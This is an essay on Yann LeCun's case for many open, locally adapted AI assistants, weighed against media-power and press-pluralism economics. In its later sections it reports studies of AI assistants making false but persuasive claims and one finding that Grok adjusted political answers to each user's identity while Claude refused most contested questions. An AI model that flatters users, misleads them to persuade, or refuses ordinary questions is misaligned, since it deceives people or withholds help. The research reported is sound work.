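# Cultural and linguistic diversity of AI assistants as a check on concentrated power over information

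## The argument for a wide choice of AI assistants

An AI assistant is a product that uses a language model to answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation. People ask assistants about medicines, election candidates, history and the law, and usually get one composed answer instead of the page of links a search engine would give them. The assistant's maker therefore has some influence over what they come to believe, and the leading makers are a small group of companies in the United States and China. One proposal for limiting these companies' influence is to have many assistants from different makers, speaking local languages and reflecting local values, much as a democracy relies on more than one newspaper.

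The best-known advocate of this proposal is Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. He was chief AI scientist at Meta until the end of 2025 and then founded AMI Labs. His proposal concerns one stage of building an assistant, so an overview of the whole process comes first.

### From base model to assistant

A developer first trains a base model, a large general model, on vast amounts of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next word in a stretch of text. The model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, it picks a word from that distribution, adds it to the text and predicts again. In a March 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun put the usual training text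 at around ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A language with little text online has little effect on the parameters. The model also picks up the values and opinions of the people who wrote the text, mostly without the developer planning it. The owner's interests influence the model through the choice of which text to buy, filter and leave out.

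A base model only continues text. To make it answer questions, the developer fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller body of text or human judgements. LeCun described two methods to Fridman. In the first, people write good answers for the model to imitate. In the second, people rate several answers to the same question, and the developer trains a small second model to predict the ratings, then adjusts the main model until its answers score well. The developer deliberately introduces values at this stage, because somebody has to decide what a good answer about abortion or Taiwan looks like. Commercial caution also affects these decisions. LeCun blamed the slant of the big companies' assistants less on their engineers' politics than on the fear of offending customers.

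The remaining stages do not change the model's parameters. The operator, the company that offers the assistant to the public, writes instructions that the model receives before each conversation and that users normally never see. These instructions can set the language of reply, exclude subjects or favour the operator's own products, and the operator can rewrite them in minutes. Many assistants also retrieve web pages and base their answers on them. The ranking of those pages, and any deals with publishers, then affect what the user reads, and a question in a language with few speakers may bring back mostly English sources.

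When a firm keeps its model's parameters on its own servers, outsiders can work only at the stages the firm opens to them, on the firm's terms. With an open-weight model, anyone may download, run and modify the trained parameters (the "weights"). A university in Dakar could fine-tune such a model on Wolof text, write its own instructions for it and connect it to the university's library, and the original developer could not switch off that copy. The university would still not know what text the developer had used for training, and it could not repeat the training.

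LeCun usually calls such models "open source", a term others define more strictly. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source and the future of European AI sovereignty* (2025) says that open-source AI requires access to more than the model. Sergio Gago of the software company Cloudera, who spoke after LeCun at the UN in 2026, argued that an open model tied to proprietary data formats and cloud services is a locked system with "an open door painted into it".

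### LeCun's case, 2023 to 2026

LeCun gave one of his fullest statements of the argument at UN headquarters in New York on 23 June 2026. He was giving the keynote on what *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1* (Richardson, 2026) describes as the event's first full day on AI. According to the United Nations transcript, he began by saying that people with a question now ask an assistant instead of going to a primary source or a library. He expected smart glasses to complete this change, with an assistant that hears and eventually sees whatever its owner does. He said that if everything people learn then passes through proprietary systems from "a handful of companies on the West Coast of the US and China", this will endanger culture, linguistic diversity, democracy and human rights, because no AI system is free of bias.

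LeCun also said that most countries lack the money or the talent to build a competitive model. He wants them to share an open base model, which governments, companies and non-profits would fine-tune for their own populations. Under his plan, Project Tapestry, many countries would train that base model jointly. The argument relies heavily on a comparison with the press, but LeCun gave it only one sentence, saying that people need a high diversity of assistants "for the same reason we need a high diversity of the press".

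The argument began as part of a dispute about regulation. In October 2023, Yann LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of seeking rules that would leave a small number of companies in control of people's "digital diet", according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). The Decoder's *Meta AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* reports that he was already naming American and Chinese companies and worrying about democracy and cultural diversity.

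By the time of the Fridman interview, LeCun's argument had shifted to bias and no longer involved China. Google's Gemini had just produced pictures of Black soldiers in Nazi uniform. LeCun responded that no company can build a system that everyone regards as unbiased, so people must have a wide choice of AI systems, as they have a wide choice of news sources in liberal democracies. He said the French government would not accept that "three companies on the west coast of the US" control what its citizens read. Meta was to supply its Llama models as the open base for these systems, and could afford to give them away because it earned its money from advertising and business customers.

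In December 2024 LeCun made the case to the UN Security Council, adding the condition that the base model be open and trained jointly by data centres around the world (UN Security Council, *9821st meeting*, 2024). He again cited Llama, with 650 million downloads and 85,000 derived models, as proof that openness works. He also drew a comparison with the printing press, which spread knowledge to more people. That comparison supports wider access to knowledge but not a variety of sources, because a single publisher who owned every press could also have spread knowledge widely.

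LeCun returned to the newspaper comparison in a July 2025 talk at the AI for Good summit. In Digital Watch's record of the talk, *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he asks for enough assistants that people can choose the bias, language and values of the one they use. He also predicts that one or two open platforms will dominate, as Linux dominates servers. The diverse assistants he has in mind would therefore be built on a highly concentrated set of platforms.

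The context of the argument then changed when Meta turned away from open release and, in June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two most powerful models, citing national security. Days later, at the VivaTech fair in Paris, LeCun said that governments were right to want sovereignty in AI, Maddyness reported. In French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he compares the bias in every model to the bias in every newspaper and warns that without diverse assistants "Democracy is in big trouble." By July he saw no credible Western supplier of open models. "They're all Chinese," he said in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026).

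The proposed supplier of the open base has changed from Meta to an international consortium, and the danger of losing access to an assistant has been added to the danger of slant. A country that fears losing access needs only one substitute that it controls, while protection against slant requires several assistants under different owners. The recent talk of sovereignty therefore supports a wide choice less than LeCun's speeches suggest.

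LeCun also has a stake in the matter. In 2024 he worked for the company that gave Llama away, and he now advises the group behind Tapestry. That is a reason to check each step of the argument.

### Six premises

LeCun does not set the steps out in order, but the argument needs six.

1. *Assistants will carry most of what people learn about the world.* LeCun's grounds are the habits he already sees and the devices he expects. The premise is false if people use assistants mainly for chores such as drafting and coding, and go on getting their news and opinions from broadcasters, newspapers, social media and one another.

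2. *No assistant is neutral.* LeCun told Fridman that bias is "in the eye of the beholder". Some facts are beyond dispute, but on much else people disagree about what a fair answer would be, and a firm that corrects its assistant to please one group tilts it in the eyes of another. This goes further than the familiar point that training text has slants, because no engineering could cure it. It would be false if people with opposed views read the same answers to contested questions and agreed that they were fair.

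3. *A few American and Chinese firms supply the assistants that people use.* The test is use, since a country may have dozens of assistants on offer and put nearly all its questions to one. The premise would fail if local or independent assistants held a large part of actual use in most countries.

4. *Those firms thereby gain power over culture and politics.* LeCun argues for this step least. Bias alone is not power: a firm has power over opinion only if it can choose the slant and the slant changes minds. His own portrait of the big companies in 2024, trimming their answers for fear of customers, Congress and lawsuits, is of firms with rather less freedom than the word "control" implies. If answers leave beliefs where they were, or if customers notice steering and leave, the premise is false.

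5. *A wide choice of assistants would check that power, as a varied press does.* A remark in LeCun's own keynote makes trouble here: "people will just use the best system that's around." He meant that the open model has to be good, but if he is right, a hundred local assistants could exist and one could still get the questions. Fridman raised another difficulty, that voters of the left and the right would each pick a model to suit them and drift further apart. LeCun replied that there must be limits on what any assistant may produce, which does not meet the point. The premise fails if people crowd onto one assistant whatever the choice, or if the many assistants give much the same answers.

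6. *Only an open base model that anyone can adapt makes such a choice possible.* One working alternative would make this false, whether a set of national models built from scratch or a law that keeps rival suppliers in business. LeCun concedes that some countries can build their own models, and rates the results good but not great, so his "only" rests on a judgement about quality. There is also an awkward fact about supply. According to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026), he himself observes that many new Chinese models are at least open-weight. An adaptable base already exists, then, and what LeCun finds missing must be something more than openness: a base whose training text many countries had a hand in choosing.

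The first four premises describe a danger and the last two a remedy, and one can accept the danger but doubt the remedy. The argument also depends on some premises more than others. Even if an assistant were perfectly neutral, the danger would remain, because its owner could rewrite its standing instructions tomorrow. If an open base were only one of several ways to achieve variety, LeCun's project would lose its special claim, but the case for variety would stand. But if assistants inform people about little, or persuade them of little, there is not much power to check. And if a wide choice does not in practice limit what any one supplier can do, the comparison with the press fails, and so does the proposal.

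### Three aims

LeCun usually argues for three aims together. He wants assistants to serve their users well, and gives the examples of a start-up that hopes to bring medical information to people in Senegal in local languages and of Indian farmers who could ask their glasses what disease their crop has. He also wants to preserve cultures, and said at RAISE that a world of a few proprietary assistants would be "the end of local culture". Finally, he wants to disperse power. In a statement for the AI Alliance, the non-profit that runs Tapestry, he gives "sovereignty and cultural diversity" as the purpose of open models and adds that a handful of private entities should not control AI.

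Suppose that one company in California built an assistant that spoke every language perfectly, knew each country's law and poetry, and never offended local custom. Users would have excellent service, and small languages might do better than they do today. But the company alone would control what the assistant told them, and could change what any of them heard from it about an election by editing one set of instructions. Conversely, ten rival firms with English-only assistants would divide that power but do nothing for a farmer who speaks only Marathi.

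Success on one count is therefore poor evidence of success on another. LeCun told Fridman about a project, funded by a founder of the Indian company Infosys, to fine-tune Llama 2 to speak all 22 of India's official languages. If the project works, it plainly serves users. Whether it helps the cultures behind those languages depends on what the model has learned besides grammar, since Meta chose the text used to train the base model. It disperses power only if many Indians come to rely on it and the people who run it decide for themselves how it answers.

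The term "sovereignty" makes the aims even harder to distinguish. A government that objects to foreign companies' control over what its citizens read may want many independent assistants, or it may want that control for itself. Both aims count as sovereignty, but only the first disperses power, and the comparison with the press does not support the second.

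## How much power over information an assistant's maker has

LeCun wants to disperse the power that a few companies have over what people learn, but has said little about how much they have. Informational power is the ability to shape what people believe by deciding what to tell them and how to frame it. A company has this power only if people get information from the company and that information changes what they believe.

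A large market share does not necessarily give an assistant's maker much influence over opinion. A company could handle nine in ten of the questions that a country's people put to assistants and still shape few opinions if most of the questions are about spreadsheets. Market share can also understate a company's power when it reaches the same people through more than one market. Competition authorities usually place a newspaper and a television channel in separate markets, because the price of one hardly affects sales of the other, but an owner of both can try to influence the same person through each. Google can similarly reach people through both its Gemini assistant and the AI summaries at the top of its search results.

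Reach, the proportion of people who use a source, comes closer to measuring informational power, but it counts a person who checks the source against nine others the same as a person who has no other source. Informational power also differs from the power to censor, or keep information from people wherever they look for it, which belongs mostly to governments. If a company stops its assistant from discussing a massacre, users can still read about it in a library. But the difference is slight for someone who relies only on the assistant, because they may never learn that there was anything to look up.

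### Attention share

In *Media Power*, the economist Andrea Prat (2018) made the idea measurable for elections. He defines a media organisation's power as its ability to make voters take electoral decisions they would not take if reporting were unbiased. In his measure, voters divide their attention equally among the sources they follow, so a voter with four sources gives each a quarter. A source's attention share is the average fraction it receives across the whole population.

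In a hypothetical country of three people, Amina gets all her information from one assistant. Ben reads a newspaper and watches television. Chloe uses the assistant, the newspaper, television and radio.

| | Assistant | Newspaper | Television | Radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Chloe | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Attention share | 5/12 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
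| Power | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.09 |

The assistant, the newspaper and the television channel each reach two people out of three, but the assistant has a much larger attention share, and nearly all of the difference comes from Amina.

The last row comes from a deliberately pessimistic model in Prat's 2015 working paper, also titled *Media Power*. Two candidates, A and B, stand for election. B's quality is a number σ between 0 and 1, A's is 1 − σ, and voters are better off with B if σ is above one half. Honest outlets carry many news items, of which a fraction σ favour B. Each voter remembers one item, drawn at random from the sources they follow, and votes for the candidate it favours. If all outlets are honest, B therefore gets a share σ of the vote, and the better candidate wins.

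Now suppose that one owner controls outlets with attention share *a* and wants A to win at any cost. These outlets report only items that favour A. The chance that a voter remembers an item favouring B drops to (1 − *a*)σ, so A can win until σ reaches 1/(2(1 − *a*)). Prat measures power by how much better than A the losing candidate can be at that limit, which is 2σ − 1. Substituting the limit for σ gives

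power = *a* / (1 − *a*),

up to a maximum of 1, which the owner reaches with half of all attention. A power of 0.2 means that the owner can overturn a lead of 20 percentage points.

If Amina started listening to the radio as well, the assistant's attention share would fall from 5/12 to 1/4 and its power from 0.71 to 0.33. If Chloe, who already has four sources, added a fifth, the assistant's power would fall only to 0.67. Giving a second source to people who have one therefore reduces the assistant's power far more than giving a fifth to people who have four. *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, Prat's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports from a survey of more than 72,000 people in 36 countries that people with few sources are more often old, female, on low incomes and without a college education.

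The result depends on voters remembering very little. Prat shows that if they remember a great deal, a source's power depends on how much the middle voter relies on it, so an outlet that fewer than half of voters follow has no power, however devoted its audience.

The formula is also an upper bound, because it assumes that voters believe what they read, never suspect the owner and never switch to another source. Prat relaxes this by supposing that only a fraction *n* of voters are naive and that the rest see through the slant. Power then becomes *na*/(1 − *na*). He estimated *n* from the spread of Fox News through American cable networks between 1996 and 2000, which by one estimate raised the Republican vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points where the channel arrived. The upper figure and an attention share of 16.3% imply that only 8.5% of voters are naive and that Fox News has a power of 0.014.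 A different estimate of the channel's influence implies that more than 80% are naive and that its power is 0.154. With 8.5% naive voters, the assistant in the three-person country would have a power of about 0.04 instead of 0.71.

The power of an assistant's maker depends on how much of people's attention the assistant has and how easily it can change their minds. Most of the evidence on attention is about news.

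### How much attention assistants get

The polling firm YouGov surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*. The report's chapter on assistants, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), found that 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call AI their main source of news.

These figures imply a small attention share. If each weekly user had three other sources of news, all assistants together would have 2.5% of attention, and their combined power would be less than 0.03 even under the pessimistic formula. Prat and Patrick Kennedy found at least one media organisation with an attention share of 8% or more in each of the 36 countries they studied, according to Columbia Business School's *Who Controls Votes*.

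The people who now get news from assistants are also hard to manipulate, because they tend to follow the news closely. Among the most intensive news consumers, 18% get news from an assistant each week, compared with 7% of people who look at the news once a day. The share is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Makers would gain much more power if their assistants spread to people who follow little news than if they added to what heavy news readers already read.

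Trust also matters, because it affects how many users are naive. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trust the news they get from chatbots, against 17% of non-users and 20% of the public. Much of this gap may come from who chooses to use chatbots, since people who already trust them are several times more likely to use them for news. The gap therefore doesn't show that using an assistant makes people trust it. Whatever the cause, an assistant's users are more inclined to believe it than the general public is.

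News is only part of what assistants tell people. A pupil who asks why the Ottoman Empire fell and a tenant who asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit would not report getting news from a chatbot. Yet both form beliefs about history or the law, and perhaps about who was in the right. In the Institute's earlier survey of six countries, weekly use of generative AI for any purpose rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025.

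Many people also read an assistant's answers in search results, without opening an assistant. According to Interface's policy brief *From Crisis to Renewal* (2026), Google's AI Overviews reach more than two billion people a month and appear on over 60% of American Google searches. Google restricts these summaries on breaking news but not on background questions, where framing can influence readers more.

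Assistants also affect how people see other sources. A third of those who use chatbots for news ask them whether a source is reliable, and 42% ask follow-up questions about a story. Prat's formula treats every source as independent, so it misses the influence an assistant has when judging the reliability of other sources. How an assistant selects its sources is another hidden influence. Interface describes a small test in which the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, put 100 news questions to four AI tools. Each tool drew heavily on one outlet, and the most cited outlet accounted for 34% of all journalistic sources in the answers. A user might think an answer draws on the whole press when it mostly paraphrases one newspaper.

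Political use appears to be a small share of conversations with AI assistants, but a large amount in total. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classified 4.3 million conversations from three public collections and found political content in 3.9% of them. The definition was broad enough to include help with an official form, and users asked for information, drafts and document work far more often than they expressed an opinion. The collections are not a representative sample of users. OpenAI reported that by July 2025 ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, who sent 18 billion messages a week. If 3.9% of those messages were political, that would be about 700 million a week.

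That total is also relevant to LeCun's premise that a few American and Chinese firms supply the assistants people use. It shows that one American product is very large, but not what share of questions that product receives in Brazil or Indonesia, or how many of its users also ask a rival. The Reuters Institute's figures combine all chatbots, so they don't show each one's share either. Testing the premise properly would take a survey of which assistants people in each country use and what else they read. The survey would also measure each firm's attention share.

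### Persuasion on request

An assistant with a large attention share would still have little power if its answers didn't change people's opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far assistants could move political opinions when instructed to try, in three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about British politics on a scale of 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points compared with a control group. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a dialogue than in a 200-word written message. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the model's effect remained.

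The experiments also tested what makes a model persuasive. Training the base model with ten times as much computing power added only 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, which OpenAI had fine-tuned differently, were 3.5 points apart. Telling the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Adapting the argument to the individual user, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. Most of the gain therefore came from fine-tuning and instructions, which the maker can change far more cheaply than the base model.

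Persuasive ability is fairly easy for others to copy. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would shift the user's opinion. At every turn, they had the main model produce at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to shift it most. This raised the effect of a small open-weight Llama model from about 6 points to 9, as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. But a campaign with a small model lacks the millions of people who already bring their questions to ChatGPT.

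A second set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared assistants with human persuaders over 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for success. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral subject, and the assistants moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters.

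The assistants' advantage over the debaters seems to lie in volume. The assistants wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the assistants did no better than debaters who had practised against them. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were bad at spotting them. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied.

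Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The assistants' effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Another of the experiments tested behaviour by letting participants give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with an assistant raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a professional fundraiser. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

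Voters' views of candidates may be harder to move than their views on policy. In an experiment published in *Nature*, more than 2,000 Americans talked to an assistant that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that the pro-Harris assistant moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris in about six minutes. The researchers also ran the experiment in Canada and Poland. According to The Spokesman-Review, assistants that argued for right-leaning politicians made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for left-leaning ones.

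These results don't directly measure Prat's naive fraction of voters. Of the people in the 2026 experiments who at first opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an assistant, but the average effect on opinion had mostly worn off five to ten months later, and an election may fall at any point in between. This timing would favour a maker who slanted answers in the last week of a campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues note that even if both sides had equal access to the best models, makers could influence such contests by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

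### Slant in ordinary answers

All of these assistants were instructed to win an argument. A company that wanted to influence its users would more likely slant ordinary answers, and there is less evidence on that.

Researchers at the University of Washington gave 299 people, about half Republicans and half Democrats, versions of ChatGPT with an explicit political bias. One test covered obscure subjects on which few people have firm views, such as covenant marriage (GeekWire, *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection*). The biased versions swayed participants within a few messages, often by reframing the discussion (UW News, *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views*, 2025). *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested framing alone, without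 open partisanship or misinformation. Its 336 participants decided whether to change US defence spending using either a neutral chatbot or one of two that framed the matter in terms of particular values. Those who used the value-framed chatbots changed their budgets significantly compared with the neutral group.

A chatbot's answers can be slanted without anyone intending it. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which people read chatbots' summaries of historical events and came away with different social and political opinions. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that this shift occurred even though the questions were neutral and the answers accurate. Of the experiments, this one is closest to what a pupil does for history homework. This kind of slant also makes a fact-checker's job much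 harder, because a summary can be true in every sentence and still favour one side through what it includes.

The same thing can happen to culture. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-4o of up to ten words as they typed, and could accept them with the tab key. The researchers did not tell the model to be American, but its most common suggestions included pizza and sushi for food, and Christmas for festivals.

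The model wrote 53% of the text in the Indian participants' assisted essays, compared with 42% for the Americans. The Indians also had to correct the suggestions more often. With the suggestions, their essays became more like the Americans' in both style and subject, and they began to describe their own food and festivals as a Western outsider might. They also finished 35% faster than Indians who wrote without suggestions, which explains why someone might accept "pizza" as a suggestion even when the true answer was biryani.

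The experiment was small, and it measured what people wrote but did not test what they believed or how they wrote the next day. The researchers also found their participants on Prolific, a website that attracts Indians who are more familiar with American culture than most. The influence is relevant to LeCun's argument because it was unintended, as OpenAI did not set out to promote pizza in India. An assistant can therefore harm a culture without anyone exercising power, even when its maker means well. But the maker does have power to the extent that it can correct the suggestions and decides whether to do so.

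### Owners who intervene

An assistant's owner can directly change what it tells users. In July 2025 a user asked Grok, the assistant of Elon Musk's company xAI, to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it named misinformation. Musk publicly called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day Grok's answer was low fertility rates, a long-standing concern of Musk's, as the New York Times reported in *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025). A newspaper proprietor who wanted to change the paper's position would have had to persuade or replace an editor, and the staff would have known.

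Musk acted in public. An owner who acted quietly would be harder to catch, partly because an assistant can give different people different answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested several assistants using scripted users who were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity. Each user asked the same questions, on subjects ranging from abortion and Catalan independence to pineapple on pizza. On contested politics, Anthropic's Claude refused most users but engaged more with conservatives, without adopting their views. Grok accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. The study describes this as political speech that its controller can change without notice. Neighbours who read the same newspaper can argue about the same article, but if an assistant adapts to each of them, neither sees what the other was told, and detecting a slant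 takes an experiment.

Customers who notice a slant can leave, which would limit an owner's power. Prat cites the minority of Italian television viewers who changed channels when Silvio Berlusconi's government altered the state broadcaster's coverage. But the people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could barely tell false claims from true ones, so they would have had little reason to leave.

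Warning people about an AI assistant can make it less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic question on which they disagreed with most economists. Some first received information about political bias in the model. The strongest version added a picture of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from the party the participant opposed. ChatGPT then had less effect on people who believed it was biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that even a short general warning offers some protection.

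These results support the idea that informed users are harder to persuade, but they also suggest that suspicion makes people resist good information as well as bad. Participants in the first experiment held views that most economists reject, so the warning made them more resistant to what was probably a sound correction. The warning also has to come from somewhere other than the assistant, which is another reason a user with a second source is much safer than a user with none.

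### Years of use

In these experiments, people talked to an assistant once or a few times and were usually paid. The results could overstate or understate the effect on a person who asks an assistant several questions a day for ten years.

The effects might build up with repeated use. An opinion that drifts back over ten months after one conversation might not do so if the person has another conversation the next day. Hackenburg and colleagues name this as a question for future research. People also return to an assistant by choice, whereas a campaign has to find its audience again each time. Long use may also change which questions people think are worth asking, and before-and-after ratings of a single statement would not measure that.

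The effects might also stay small. Few people outside an experiment spend 14 minutes discussing one policy with a machine, as participants in the 2026 study typically did. People also learn from friends, opponents and events, and they would trust an assistant less if it were plainly wrong about the price of bread. Repeating an argument to someone who has already heard it may add little.

Simulations can explore the long run, but only by assuming how people behave. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models a network in which 60% of users pass their communication through an AI with a slant. The average opinion always moved towards the AI's slant, and it moved further when people were less stubborn. The shift was largest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side. This is worrying for close elections, but the result depends on a figure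 for stubbornness that no one has measured over years of real use.

The best evidence on how television affects voting comes from the spread of Fox News. Cable companies happened to introduce the channel in some towns years before others, so economists could compare elections in the two groups. Researchers have no such comparison group for assistants, because assistants became available to almost everyone in a country at once, and when a maker rewrites an assistant's instructions, the new version can reach all its users the same day.

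## How far the comparison with a varied press holds

LeCun proposes to limit the power of assistant makers by having more of them. He assumes that a varied press protects democracy and that varied assistants would too. Economists and lawyers have studied how a varied press protects people, and their explanations depend on conditions that newspapers meet more easily than assistants do.

### Kinds of pluralism

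External pluralism is diversity that comes from many independent suppliers, each free to choose its own editorial position. Britain's national newspapers work this way. Neither the left-leaning Guardian nor the right-leaning Daily Telegraph has to be politically balanced, but a reader can buy either. The equivalent for AI assistants would be a market in which OpenAI, a Senegalese university and a French newspaper group each ran an assistant and decided its politics for themselves.

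Under internal pluralism, a single supplier has a duty to present a range of views. The BBC, for example, has to give all the main parties airtime during an election, whatever its editors think of them. An AI assistant would practise internal pluralism by setting out the main positions fairly when asked about nuclear power. According to a Council of Europe study, European policy began with internal pluralism in public service broadcasting, and turned to limits on concentrated ownership after governments opened the market to private companies.

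Neither kind guarantees exposure diversity, the range of views that people meet in practice. A town may have twelve newspapers on sale while everyone reads the same one. Likewise, a country with forty assistants has little exposure diversity if one of them gets nearly all the questions. In *The algorithm's grip*, Pal explains that interest in exposure is growing because attention has replaced outlets as the scarce resource.

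Exposure also depends on what an assistant puts into its answers. *ChatGPT as a news recommender system* compared the sources in ChatGPT's replies on its website with those in replies through its programming interface, and found a range of sources but limited exposure diversity. Nielsen (2026), in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, applied a standard index of market concentration to the British test of 100 news questions described earlier, and found AI tools more concentrated than other ways of reaching news.

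LeCun is asking for external pluralism. Internal pluralism at OpenAI would last only as long as OpenAI wanted it to.

### Why the number of owners matters

Daniel Ho and Kevin Quinn compared newspapers' editorials on Supreme Court decisions before and after five mergers and found no systematic loss of diversity, which seemed to make limits on media mergers unnecessary. The American legal scholar C. Edwin Baker defended the limits in *Viewpoint diversity and media ownership*. He argued that the finding was irrelevant because the case for many owners doesn't rest on how much their opinions differ.

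Baker's case for dispersed media ownership rests partly on equality. Democracies give each citizen one vote, and he thought they should distribute power over public debate in the same spirit. He didn't want everyone to have an equal audience, because that would produce babble. He accepted that an outlet could grow as large as its readers made it, but saw no need for its owner to own several others. He also thought everyone should be able to find an outlet that represents them or addresses their concerns. A Wolof speaker who can choose only among Californian assistants has no such outlet, even if all of them describe Senegal respectfully.

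Baker's other main argument is about safety. He called the worst danger the "Berlusconi effect", after the Italian businessman who bought the country's three main private television networks and became prime minister. Such abuses may be too rare to show up in statistics, but engineers add safeguards to nuclear power plants without waiting for a meltdown. With more owners, more people can decide to investigate the powerful, and a corrupt official has to bribe or frighten more people. In 1970 the Federal Communications Commission, the American broadcasting regulator, said it preferred 51 licence holders in a city to 50, because the 51st might be the one to help solve a local crisis.

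Outlets' funding and their owners' other businesses matter as well as the number of owners. Baker (2002), in *Media Concentration*, wanted outlets with different sources of money, since a threat that works on one may not work on another. He also distrusted conglomerates. When the New York Times published articles on problems with prescription medicines, drug companies threatened to withdraw their advertising from medical magazines that the paper's owner also published. The Times then sold the magazines. Google, which also sells advertising, phones and cloud computing, would have a harder time selling off any business that a government or large customer threatened.

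*Rationing the Infinite*, a review of Baker's book *Media Concentration and Democracy*, asks whether it still makes sense to treat media as a scarce resource to be shared fairly after the changes the internet has brought. This is a good objection to rules about who may publish, but a weaker one to Baker's concern with influence, because he counted only outlets that people in power cannot ignore. He pointed out that the alternative press had often exposed abuses that nobody acted on.

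If Baker is right, getting nearly the same answers from ten companies' assistants in a test wouldn't show that having ten companies was pointless, because their answers could still diverge when one company came under pressure. One company offering ten assistants with ten political outlooks wouldn't satisfy him. LeCun wants assistants to preserve cultures as well as disperse power, so he also needs their answers to differ.

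### What it costs to silence the press

Baker thought it plausible that a larger press would be harder to corrupt. Besley and Prat (2006) worked out how much harder in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand*. The paper studies capture, in which a government or other interest controls what an outlet suppresses or promotes. Prat also devised the measure of attention share.

In their model a politician in office is either good or bad, and voters can't tell which before the election. If the politician is bad, there is some chance that the country's *n* news outlets all obtain proof. They can publish it or hide it, but they can't invent it. Readers divide equally among the outlets that publish the story. The whole audience is worth *a*, so an outlet that publishes alone earns *a*, and if *m* outlets publish, each earns *a*/*m*. One report is enough to inform every voter.

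The politician can privately offer each outlet a payment for its silence, either as a bribe or as a law that favours the owner's other businesses. A payment worth £1 to the outlet costs the politician £τ, where τ reflects the legal risk and trouble of passing on favours. Re-election is worth *r* to the politician.

Suppose that there are three newspapers, the story is worth £12 million, τ is 1.5 and re-election is worth £100 million. The politician gains nothing unless every paper keeps quiet. An owner who expects the other two to stay silent can earn the full £12 million by publishing alone, so the politician has to offer each owner that much, rather than the £4 million each would earn if all three published. Because τ is 1.5, each £12 million payment costs the politician £18 million, and silencing all three papers costs £54 million.

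The politician buys the press if the total, *n*τ*a*, is less than *r*. The press is therefore captured when

*n* < *r* / (τ*a*),

and independent when *n* is larger. Here the threshold is 100/18, or about 5.6. Five papers cost £90 million, which is worth paying, and six cost £108 million, which isn't. The story is worth £12 million to the whole industry however many papers there are, but each new paper adds £18 million to the price of hiding it.

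Voters gain a good deal from the sixth newspaper. Suppose half of all politicians are good and the press has an 80% chance of obtaining proof against a bad one. If the press is captured, voters have a 50% chance of a good government after the election. An independent press raises that chance to 70%, because voters replace most of the bad politicians and half of the replacements are good.

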